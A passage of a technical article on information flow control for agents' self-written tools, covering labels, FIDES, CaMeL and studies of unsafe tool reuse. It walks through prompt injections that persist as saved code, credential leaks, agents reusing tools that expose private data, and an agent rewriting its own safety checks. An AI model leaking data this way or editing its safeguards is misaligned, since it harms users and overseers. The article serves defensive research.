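# Enforcing information flow limits on tools that AI agents write and reuse themselves

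## Self-written tools and data confidentiality

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a database query, or a function that sends an email. Programmers used to write all of them, but many agents now write some of their own. A self-written tool is a short program that an agent writes when no existing tool fits its task. The agent runs the program and saves it in a tool library, which is kept between tasks, so that it can call the program again later.

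A self-written tool may handle salaries, medical notes or customer emails even though no person has read its code. Information flow control, a branch of computer security, addresses this risk by labelling data and using the labels to enforce rules on where the data may go after a program has read it. The basic theory dates from the 1970s, and researchers are now adapting it to agents along with some related techniques. A type checker can find forbidden flows in code before the code runs. Capabilities are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and permit its use. A sandbox limits which files, networks and system calls a program can reach. Proof-carrying code comes with a formal proof that it obeys a stated policy, and the recipient checks that proof.

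### How an agent writes, saves and reuses a tool

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. The language model GPT-4 writes a function for the task at hand, such as crafting a stone shovel. The system runs the function in the game and returns any error messages and game feedback to GPT-4 for another attempt, for up to four rounds. A second GPT-4 agent checks whether the program has achieved the task. If it has, the system stores the function in a library, indexed by an embedding of a short description (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together). For each new task, the system computes an embedding of a rough plan and the current state of the game, then adds the five closest functions to the prompt. GPT-4 can call these functions or build larger ones out of them.

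Wang and colleagues put the agent into a fresh world with four tasks it had never attempted. Using its library, the agent completed all four in each of three trials. Making a golden sword took 18 rounds of prompting on average with the library and 30 without it. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all four tasks on its own but completed three of them at least once after the researchers gave it Voyager's functions. So a tool can remain in use after the task it was written for is finished, and other agents can use it too.

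*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to mathematics problems and separated the tool from its use more sharply. In the creation stage, the model writes a general function with documentation, such as one that solves any system of three equations. In the decision stage, it writes code that calls this function with the problem's numbers. An ordinary interpreter then runs both together, and if an error occurs, the model receives the error report and corrects the code. The same tool can be reused because it contains only the method and receives the data when it is called. To test reuse, Qian and colleagues assembled 100 sets of three questions that shared a core concept but differed in their story. When a correct tool from one question was available for the other two, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3%. Results improved in 39 sets and got worse in two. Some of the model's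 tools were wrappers around an existing service, and others called further self-written tools, so a single call can run a chain of code that no person has looked at.

In 2025 the agent Alita extended the cycle from games and mathematics to general assistance. Alita starts with very few built-in tools. It works out what is missing, searches public code repositories for useful material, writes a script and runs it in a separate software environment. If the script gives the expected result, Alita packages it as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. According to the summary in *Phronix* (2026), Alita answered 75.15% of the questions on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, at the first attempt. *Phronix* presents a newer research system that learns from complete runs of an agent. The system turns behaviour that is always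 the same into executable tools, keeps matters of judgement as written guidance, and puts both in a store that later tasks share.

The same cycle now runs in software that anyone can install. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* introduces an assistant that runs on a user's own server, takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram, and improves with use. The assistant saves what it learns as "skills", which Nous Research's *Skills System* describes as folders with written instructions and, optionally, helper scripts. Its standing instructions are to record a skill after it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, found its way past errors, or received a correction from the user. In later sessions it first sees only the skills' names and short descriptions, and it loads a full skill when a task calls for it. A skill can list requirements, such as an access key for an outside service, and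 once the user has supplied the key, Hermes passes it to the skill's scripts automatically.

By default, Hermes writes, changes and deletes its own skills without human approval. It can also do this in a background review that runs after a conversation turn. Users can turn on a setting that holds every write until a person accepts or rejects it.

### What changes when the agent is the author

Voyager and Alita added a tool to their libraries only after testing that it worked. A tool that correctly averages salaries but also copies them to a public folder would pass such a test. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that self-generated tools come with no external audit trail. Hermes scans skills that users install from outside sources and has a separate scanner for skills the agent writes itself. The second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in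 the content but does not trace where data go.

Nobody has declared what a self-written tool reads and writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed at Microsoft that labels the result of every tool call. To label results correctly, the system must know which stored data a tool may read and which it may change. A programmer can supply that information for a conventional tool, but a self-written tool has only the description that the model gave it. For example, the tool-creation prompt in *Mem²Evolve* (2026), a self-improving agent, asks the model for a complete Python module to save as a file. The prompt supplies a name, a description, the core logic, the input parameters and the output format, none of which concerns the confidentiality of the data.

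The set of tools also keeps growing. A security team can list a conventional agent's tools before deployment and decide what each one may access. If an agent extends its own library, that list is out of date as soon as the agent saves a new tool. Lin and colleagues add that useful tools tend to stay in the library, whether or not they are dangerous.

An outsider can also influence an agent as it writes a tool. Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that gets a model to follow an outsider's instructions. Costa and colleagues describe a malicious email in the user's mailbox that tells the agent to forward another email to a stranger. Lin and colleagues argue that such an attack on a conventional agent ends with the session, because a reset returns the agent to its starting state. An agent that writes tools can turn the injected instruction into code and save it, and that code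 remains in later sessions even after the email is gone.

Self-written tools can expose private data even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied self-improving agents in ordinary operation and found that risky tools were common. An agent may take code from a public repository because it looks useful and miss a flaw in it. It may also reuse a tool that was harmless in one domain in another where it exposes private data. Hurried human programmers make both mistakes too, but they or a colleague usually check the code before it runs on sensitive data such as payroll records.

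### The payroll example

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a confidential file, payroll.csv, with one row per employee. On Monday a manager in the personnel department asks for the average salary. No tool in the library does this, so the agent writes one:

```
def average_column(path, column):
    rows = read_csv(path)
    return sum(float(r[column]) for r in rows) / len(rows)
```

The agent runs the tool, gives the manager the figure, and saves the tool with the description "Computes the average of a numeric column in a CSV file." On Thursday somebody else asks the agent to publish a few statistics about the company on its public website. The planner (the model, or the part of the agent, that chooses the next tool call) finds average_column in the library. It can safely call the tool on the results of a public customer survey, but if it calls the tool on payroll.csv, perhaps because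 the request mentioned pay or because of something it read on a web page, the agent will publish a figure that depends on confidential salaries.

The code is identical and works correctly in both cases. A reviewer who read those three lines on Monday would have been right to approve them. Code review is useful, but it would have missed this problem, which arises when a particular input is sent to a particular destination. Nobody could have foreseen that combination on Monday.

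Access control is not enough either, because it decides whether a program may use a resource but does not track where a number came from once the program has read it. On Thursday, the agent may read the payroll file as part of its job and post to the website as part of its task. Each permission is legitimate on its own. The company could stop this leak by refusing web access to any agent that can read the payroll, but that would also block the harmless survey page.

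*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds a runtime around this distinction. Before each operation, the runtime checks whether the process may perform it on the resource in question. An operation that sends data out must also pass a second check, on whether that particular data may go to that particular recipient. The aim is to let an agent expand what it can request, for example by writing a new tool, without expanding what it may affect or where its information may go.

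### Labels, sources and sinks

The second kind of check needs labels, which are marks on data that record how secret it is (confidentiality) or how far one can trust it (integrity). The standard way to organise labels, which Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976, is a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a well-defined combination. Costa and colleagues use the same construction for agents.

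The smallest useful scheme for confidentiality has two labels, L for public ("low") and H for secret ("high"), ordered L ⊑ H. Data may move up this order but not down. A source is a place where data enter the system and get their first label, so payroll.csv is a source with label H and the survey file is a source with label L. A sink is a place where data leave the protected system, such as a web request, an email or a public file. The company website is a sink with label L because anybody can read it. Data with label ℓ may go to a sink with label s only if ℓ ⊑ s, so the website may receive survey results (L ⊑ L) but not salaries (H ⋢ L).

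Tools rarely pass data on unchanged, so the system also needs a rule for labeling data derived from several sources. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that respects the restrictions of both. With two levels, L (public) and H (secret), L ⊔ H = H. An average gets the join of the labels of all the cells it uses, so one secret cell makes the result secret.

Real organisations have more than two levels of secrecy, and the scheme extends easily to handle them. Costa and colleagues describe labels that are sets of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the salaries, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the performance reviews, then only Ben and Chloe may read a table that draws on both, because the join of two sets of readers is their intersection. Before an email goes out, the system checks that every recipient is in the set. Anyone can read a public web page,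 so only data that everyone may read can go there.

Integrity labels work the same way, but they guard against untrusted data coming in rather than secrets going out. Trusted data get the label T and untrusted data the label U, with T ⊑ U. The join of the two is U, so a text that mixes the company's own records with a paragraph from an unknown website counts as untrusted. Systems can carry both labels as a pair. The payroll file would be (T, H) and a page from the open web (U, L). Anything the agent produces from the two together is (U, H), the worst combination, because it is secret and open to an outsider's influence. Costa and colleagues use the integrity label to block important actions when untrusted text has influenced the choice of action. The confidentiality label limits the damage if an injection manipulates the planner anyway.

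### Noninterference, explicit flows and implicit flows

Labels are bookkeeping, and it helps to know what the bookkeeping is supposed to achieve. The strictest goal is noninterference, the property that changing secret inputs never changes what a public observer sees. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two sets of data agree on everything labelled L, whatever the differences in the parts labelled H. A deterministic program P satisfies noninterference if, for all d₁ and d₂,

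d₁ ≈ d₂ ⟹ P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂)

In words, two runs whose public inputs agree must have public outputs that agree.

The bad version of Thursday's task violates noninterference. If the payroll holds three salaries of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, the page shows an average of 50,000. If the third salary changes to 90,000 and everything public, including the request and the page layout, stays the same, the page shows 60,000. The public output has changed even though the public inputs have not. This matters in practice with so few employees, because anyone who knows two of the salaries can work out the third from the average. With ten thousand employees, most people would be happy to publish the average, but noninterference still forbids it. Releasing it requires declassification, a deliberate and authorised lowering of the label.

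Data can reach a public output in two ways. In the snippets below, salary is secret and report goes to the website. The first shows an explicit flow, in which the program copies a secret value or computes something from it:

```
monthly = salary / 12
report = monthly
```

The second shows an implicit flow, a leak through which branch the program takes:

```
report = "under 100,000"
if salary >= 100000: report = "100,000 or more"
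```

Both possible values of `report` are harmless constants in the code, but a reader of the website still learns whether the salary is above or below 100,000. The leak occurs even when the program skips the assignment in the second line, because an unchanged `report` is informative too. This makes implicit flows hard to detect for any system that tracks only the values a program moves.

Implicit flows can arise from an agent's planning as well as from its code. If the planner reads the payroll and uses it to decide whether to call the publishing tool, the call itself reveals something about the payroll, even if its content is blank. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would come close to forbidding any tool call that may write public data after any call that may have read secret data. Their system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property called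 explicit secrecy. It stops secret values, and anything computed from them, from reaching public places, but an observer who sees the order in which the agent calls its tools may still infer a limited amount. The property also doesn't cover covert channels such as timing. This is a reasonable tradeoff for the payroll page, since the average is an explicit flow that FIDES could stop, although something like the comparison with 100,000 can still get through.

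### Whom the guarantees trust

Any guarantee depends on some components working correctly, and together these form the trusted computing base. In designs meant for self-written code, this is usually a runtime outside the model that keeps the labels, checks the permissions and carries out the effects. The model and everything it produces are untrusted. Zhang explicitly assumes that an adversary may control the model's output, the files and web pages it reads, the results of its tools and the source code of the tools it writes, and the system relies on none of these to enforce policy. The runtime therefore has to reach the right decision about the website even if the code of average_column is hostile.

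Such a runtime is small compared with a language model, but not in absolute terms. Zhang's list of trusted parts includes the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator who approves a release. The guarantee covers only what passes through the runtime, so the design does not prevent a trusted recipient from forwarding the data after receiving it.

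Costa and colleagues trust the language model, the system messages and the tool descriptions, and assume an adversary can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. FIDES does not need the model to resist injection, because its policy checks run outside the model and give the same answer even if an injection succeeds. But trusting tool descriptions suits a library that developers wrote. The same model wrote both the description and the code of average_column, possibly just after reading a hostile web page, so there is no obvious reason to trust the description more than the code.

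## How self-written tools leak data

The average_column tool from the payroll example is harmless until the agent uses it on the wrong file. Other stored tools contain a password or a private file path in their source code. Some are suitable for the data in the first task but not for more sensitive data in a later one, and some are safe only if the agent performs a check, which it may forget to do. Tools that are harmless individually can also leak data when an agent uses them in sequence.

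### Secrets and destinations in the source code

Suppose the payroll file sits on a password-protected server. The quickest way for the agent to write a working tool is to put the password in the code:

```
def fetch_payroll():
    return download("payroll.csv", password="tulip-4417")
```

The tool works, so the agent saves it. Anyone who can read the tool library, which may include an agent working for a different user, can then read the password. File paths can also reveal private information. A tool that opens /home/ana/disciplinary/ben.csv reveals that Ana keeps a disciplinary file on Ben, even to a reader who cannot open the file. Lin and colleagues list access keys, cached credentials, patterns in user data, task histories and file paths among the things a tool can carry between contexts. They add that some agents keep searchable records of past tool runs, which can bring the same material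 into later sessions.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in skills shared on a public marketplace. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills at random, searched their code and instructions for signs of leaks, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 107 had credentials written directly into the code. Debug output was a much more common problem, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities. For example, a programmer might print a variable that contains a key while checking that the code works. In an ordinary program the output goes to the programmer's screen, but agent frameworks feed it back into the model's context, where a later question can retrieve it.

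The 3.1% figure comes from a public marketplace, so it does not apply to an agent's private library, but agents might still hard-code credentials in the tools they write. Chen and colleagues saw signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the cases with hard-coded credentials, so models evidently do help to write such code. The study gives no comparable figure for clean skills, so this doesn't show that models are worse than people in this respect.

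A tool's source code can also determine where data goes. *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy harms in published skills, describes a skill that answers questions about a user's Apple Health data. It sends the user's question and an access key to an outside company that the skill's description never mentions. Another skill copies the user's entire Chrome browsing history to a temporary folder that everyone on the machine can read, and never deletes the copy.

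### Reuse where privacy needs are stricter

A tool that removes enough personal data from one dataset can leave too much in the next. Shao and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 a customer database and asked it to remove the main personal identifiers. According to the request, the database always had columns called "name" and "phone". The agent wrote and saved a tool that looks for column headings on a fixed list of words like these. The next request concerned medical records, which a commercial team was waiting to analyse. These contained names and phone numbers, along with postal codes, ages, appointment times, hospital departments and medication. The agent reused its tool, which misses the postal code, age and department. Somebody who knows roughly where a patient lives, how old they are and which department they visited may be able to pick out their row.

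The researchers staged this case and nudged the agent towards the mistake by mentioning a tight deadline in the second request and asking the agent to use its existing data processing capabilities. Real users write such requests too, so the example is realistic, but it shows only that the failure can happen.

In another of their task pairs, the agent first has to share a promotional poster with the participants of an event through a public link, and then share a draft financial report with the board. If it reuses the poster tool for the report, anyone with the link can open the report.

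Lin and colleagues warn that one person's private information can surface in another person's task if several users share a store with weak separation, or if an agent passes its memories on to a successor. Their warning is about written memories, but a skill can also mix instructions with facts from old tasks. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which an agent distilled skills from a person's private history. Those skills concentrated sensitive facts about the person and made the person easier to impersonate.

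### Missing checks and chains of permitted tools

A stored tool that emails a file to whatever address it receives can leak data even if its code is sound, unless something checks that the recipient is allowed to see the file. In conventional software, a programmer can build that check into the steps around the mailing function once. An agent puts those steps together anew for each task and may leave the check out.

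Several tools used together may leak data without any single step looking wrong. A company could reasonably approve one tool that reads a file, another that summarises text and a third that sends email, yet together they let the agent email a summary of the payroll to a stranger. Lin and colleagues argue that sandboxing cannot prevent this when each tool in the chain has permission to do its part. Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical, because a library of 20 tools allows 6,840 sequences of three distinct tools and a library of 40 allows 59,280. The agent may also save a whole sequence as one new tool, which hides the separate steps under a single name.

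### How often agents create and reuse unsafe tools

Shao and colleagues published the main measurement in September 2025. They built an agent based on Alita's design and gave it 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. The second was similar but potentially risky, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. The researchers told the agent to create tools only if they were reusable and said it would be rewarded for helpful ones, but gave it no instructions about security.

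Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the record of the second task alongside examples of vulnerable code. It judged whether the agent had acted safely and, if not, what caused the failure. Some failures came from a vulnerability in the stored tool, while others occurred because the agent used a sound tool unsafely, typically by skipping a check.

Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Vulnerable tools accounted for an average of 34.5% of cases and unsafe use of sound tools for 31.0%, so a perfect inspection of the stored code would have missed nearly half of the failures. Unsafe use was the more common fault for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B, at 40% against 28%.

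Shao and colleagues write in their introduction that agents built on leading models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases, and Lin and colleagues repeat this. But Shao and colleagues' results table gives 76.0% for GPT-4o alone, and that number includes the cases in which its tool was sound.

These figures don't measure how often tools leak confidential data. Each of the 25 cases targets a different type of vulnerability, and many have little to do with secrecy. The archive case, for instance, is about overwriting files outside the chosen folder. The researchers also picked situations in which something could go wrong, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower.

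People with expertise in AI safety also assessed all 25 cases for two of the models, which provides a check on Gemini's verdicts as the judge. Their agreement with Gemini, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Qwen3-235B. This is good agreement, but with 25 cases per model, a single changed verdict moves a rate by four percentage points.

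### Results for newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a similar test on 11 newer models. The test again had 25 cases with two rounds each. In the first round, the agent wrote a tool and stored it. In the second, it got a similar but sensitive task, received the three stored tools whose descriptions best matched the task, and decided whether to use one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the judge.

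The rate of unsafe reuse ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 43%. The report's rate of zero before the agents could store tools means little, because they had none to reuse.

It is unclear whether the fall from 65.5% to 43% means that newer models are safer in general, because the two studies counted unsafe cases differently. Liu and colleagues counted a case only if the agent reused its stored tool and the outcome was unsafe, whereas the earlier study counted any unsafe handling of the second task. An agent that ignored its library and wrote new, unsafe code would therefore count as unsafe only in the earlier study. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56% on the narrower count, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the broader one, so there is no sign of improvement there. GPT-5.2 looks better than the older OpenAI models, which scored between 60% and 76%, but the difference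 in counting may explain some of the gap. Developers have since released stronger models than any in either study.

### Asking the model to check its own tools

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues tried reminding ten of their models that self-created tools, reused tools and downloaded code might all be unsafe, and that the agent should put security first when creating, choosing and running them.

| Model | Unsafe reuse without reminder | Unsafe reuse with reminder |
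|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Max | 44% | 36% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 32% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52% | 44% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% |

With the reminder, seven models improved, two stayed the same and Kimi K2 got worse. The average fell from 43% to 35%, or two cases out of 25, and Gemini 3 Pro accounted for half of that drop. GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.1 each improved by only one case. A reminder is easy to add and seems worth having, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an agent with medical records.

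The same reminder worked much better against malicious code from outside. In a separate test, the researchers offered agents public software projects with harmful code hidden in them. The reminder cut the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse from 86% to 3%, but did not change its rate of unsafe reuse. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar effect with older models, when a request to assess a project's safety raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7% to 69%. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can find hidden malicious code by looking for it. A sound tool used in the wrong setting contains nothing suspicious, so the model has to notice what is missing from its own plan.

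Lin and colleagues see a deeper problem in having the agent that writes a tool also validate it. An agent that fails to treat a postal code as identifying a patient when it writes the tool may well make the same mistake when it checks the tool. If the agent can rewrite its own safeguards and finds that it works faster without them, it may also change the checking procedure. In a case study of two open-source frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, they found that a security scanner does not necessarily cover the route by which an agent saves its own work.

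### Separate checks at saving and at reuse

Shao and colleagues propose two checks. A program would scan each new tool for vulnerabilities before it enters the library, and a separate model would judge whether the tool is safe in its new context each time the agent wants to reuse it. These checks match the two kinds of fault they found, but Shao and colleagues did not test them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, calls for records of where each saved item came from and a way to withdraw it later. It does not claim that existing systems enforce these requirements.

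Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first check in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. They studied agents that write tools for detecting dangerous actions by other agents. Even among these safety tools, more than 20% had vulnerabilities on average when DeepSeek or GPT-4o wrote them. A separate auditing agent then reviewed the tools and sent faulty ones back for repair. This cut the share of risky tools from 44.8% to 8.2% in programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.9% to 1.9% in finance tasks with GPT-4o. Separating the author from the auditor seems to help a good deal, but a language model did the scoring, and it may miss some of the same faults as the auditor.

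*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested checks at both points, on saved skills that consist mainly of written procedures. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, somebody asks only for the usual scripts on a new machine. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that machine's settings file to the same outside address.

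In the SafeEvolve experiments, agents worked through a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only their skill library. On OpenClaw, unprotected agents caused harm in 21.3% of those final tasks. SafeEvolve has a model score each new skill for risk and remove unsafe passages before saving it. When agents reuse skills, it ranks them by usefulness and risk, and it retires those that have led to harm. This cut the harm rate to 4.0%, but it also reduced the share of final tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version that tests whether a repaired skill still works, agents caused harm in 5.3% of the final tasks and completed 52.0%.

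SecureClaw, an existing tool that audits an OpenClaw installation by fixed rules, did almost as well on harm, at 4.7%, and the agents completed 60.0% of the tasks. This suggests that simple checks outside the model deserve more attention. Harm in these tests includes more than leaks, and most of it came from malicious tasks that the researchers planted. When they replaced those tasks with harmless ones, average harm across all combinations of agents and learning methods fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

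SafeEvolve's check at reuse is also weaker than the one Shao and colleagues proposed. It relies on a skill's risk score and past record and does not test whether the skill should handle this data for this recipient, so it could easily have approved average_column on Thursday.

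## Tracking labels while tools run

Dynamic information flow control checks during each run whether a tool's result may go to a destination such as a public website. The answer depends on the data the tool handles in that run, so the tool's past record can't determine it. Data enters the system with a label. Whenever a tool or a model produces something new, the system labels the result with the join of its inputs' labels. When a tool call would send data out, the system compares the data's label with the sink's label and allows or refuses the call. This comparison doesn't use a language model, so an injected instruction cannot override it.

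The hard part of tracking labels is determining which data influenced a result. A model's answer may depend on anything in its prompt, and an unreviewed program's output may depend on any file the program could open. FIDES and CaMeL, two designs from 2025, handle this problem differently.

### The FIDES planning loop

In Costa and colleagues' FIDES, a loop outside the model carries out every step. The planner reads the latest message and requests another query to the language model, a tool call or a final answer. Messages, tool arguments, tool results and stored data all carry labels. The model's reply gets the join of the labels on all the messages in its prompt, since there is no precise way to trace which messages shaped it.

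For a call to a tool f with n arguments, the loop computes

label of result = ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ (the join of τ(x) for every x in R(f))

Here ℓ_f is the label of the decision to call the tool, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments, R(f) is the set of stored items the tool may read, and τ(x) is the label of item x. Any stored item the tool may write gets the same label as the result. The loop checks the policy before each call, and the tool runs only if the call passes.

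A basic planner with these rules soon gets stuck, because once it has read one secret result, its whole conversation and every later call count as secret. This is called label creep. FIDES reduces label creep by hiding data from the planner. If a result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the loop fills in the real value, with its label, just before the call.

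Under these rules, and looking only at confidentiality, the bad version of Thursday's payroll task would go like this:

1. The request has label L (public), so the conversation starts at L.
2. The planner asks to run average_column on payroll.csv. The call sends nothing out, so it passes the check.
3. The tool may read the payroll, which has label H (secret), so the result gets L ⊔ H = H. FIDES puts the average in a variable, and the conversation stays at L.
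4. The planner asks to publish the variable on the website. The loop fills in the value, finds that data labelled H would go to a sink labelled L, and refuses the call.

When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which raises the conversation's label, or ask a quarantined model, a separate language model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with a matching label. The planner can also require a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, and FIDES records the type with the label. A policy may then let a yes-or-no answer through because it carries at most one bit of information.

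### CaMeL and code written for the task

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. Its planner receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python, whereas the FIDES planner chooses one tool call at a time.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, asks a quarantined model for the address, and passes the address to the mailing tool. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program was written before the email was fetched, but it can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. Willison proposed the split between a planning model and a quarantined model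 in 2023, and he credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw in the design.

CaMeL deals with the flaw by using a custom interpreter that runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Every value carries tags listing its sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, but the tags work as labels and do not grant access. At each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function receives the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

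For the payroll page, the planner might write:

```
average = average_column("payroll.csv", "salary")
text = "Average salary: " + str(average)
publish(page="about", content=text)
```

If the result of the first line carries the payroll's permitted readers, `text` inherits them, and the policy for `publish` blocks the call because anyone can read the website. The planning model never receives the number. The policy blocks the call only at the third line, after the earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, but leave rules that depend on actual values or readers to CaMeL's interpreter.

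In normal mode, the interpreter tracks only data flow, so a value depends on the values the program used to compute it. Strict mode also tracks control flow, by adding a condition's label to whatever the program does under that condition. Suppose the plan publishes the fixed sentence "Our pay is competitive" only if the average salary exceeds 50,000. The sentence contains no salary data, so normal mode would let it through. In strict mode, the publishing call inherits the comparison's secret label, so the policy can refuse it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL blocking this kind of leak in a banking example, where an email would go out only if the account balance was above a threshold.

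### Tracking around a tool and inside it

FIDES treats every tool as a black box and labels its output from the outside. This works badly for average_column because the agent wrote it to read the secret data from a file. Its arguments, a file path and a column name, are both public, so joining only their labels would label the average salary as public.

The set R(f) in the formula is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to supply it. Since average_column can open any path, a safe R(f) has to include every file the agent can reach, including the payroll. The average of the public survey then gets label H too, and FIDES blocks publication of the harmless page. The label would be more precise if the tool took the rows as its argument, because the rows would already have the right label. A runtime that handles every file access could also use the labels of the files the tool opened.

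Tracking labels inside the code avoids the need for R(f). The interpreter labels the rows when the program reads them and carries the labels through each cell to the sum and the average. It correctly labels the payroll average H and the survey average L.

Tracking labels inside a tool also helps when the tool returns several values. If the agent writes a tool that returns one average from the survey and another from the payroll, a black-box rule marks both as secret. An interpreter that tracks each value can mark the survey average as public, so the agent can still publish it.

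However, the interpreter has to run the tool's code itself, and CaMeL's interpreter can't run average_column as it stands. The tool is a user-defined function, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's version of Python doesn't allow user-defined or recursive functions. The agent could repeat the same lines in each new plan, where CaMeL would track them. It could also save the function as an external tool, but then the interpreter would have access only to the function's inputs and outputs. So CaMeL is better suited to code that a model writes for a single task than to a library of saved tools.

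An interpreter must also handle every feature of its language correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic types, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to examine and change itself) rule out strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security. Garby and colleagues found an error in CaMeL's integrity labels. When a program inserts an untrusted value into text, the interpreter treats the value as trusted.

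### Branches that the program does not take

Implicit flows are difficult even for an interpreter without such mistakes, because it follows only one run of the program. Suppose `salary` is secret and `report` goes to the website:

```
low = True
report = "100,000 or more"
if salary >= 100000: low = False
if low: report = "under 100,000"
```

A monitor might raise a variable's label whenever the program changes the variable under a secret condition. If the salary is 120,000, the program sets `low` to False and the monitor gives it label H. The program then skips the last assignment, so `report` keeps its original text and its public label. If the salary is 80,000, the program skips the first assignment instead, so `low` remains True and public. The last line then changes `report`, but the monitor doesn't raise its label because the condition is labeled public. In both cases, the website gets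 the right answer and `report` stays public.

Garby and colleagues trace this example to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton and show that CaMeL's interpreter has the same gap. The skipped assignment reveals as much as the one that runs, but a monitor that watches a single run applies no labels on the branch the program didn't take.

In 2009, Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan proposed a remedy called the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. The monitor stops the program if it tries to change a public variable under a secret condition, rather than raising the variable's label. With a salary of 120,000, the program stops when it tries to change `low`, so it publishes nothing. With a salary of 80,000, it runs to the end and publishes "under 100,000".

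A reader who knows how the program works can still learn from a missing page that the salary is at least 100,000. The rule's formal guarantee is therefore termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores whatever an observer learns from whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a language model generates during the run.

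A single run leaks at most one bit in this way, but repeated runs can leak much more. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs its interpreter inside a retry loop that doesn't track labels, so a series of blocked attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. Their agent, Randori, tests its plan on artificial data until the plan works and only then uses the real data.

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule also stops some harmless programs, such as one that changes a temporary variable under a secret condition and never publishes that variable. A type checker that examines both branches before the program runs can allow some of these programs.

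### Task success, attacks and cost

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and its attacks plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that FIDES and a basic planner, both using GPT-4o, completed without attacks in 2025.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
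|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

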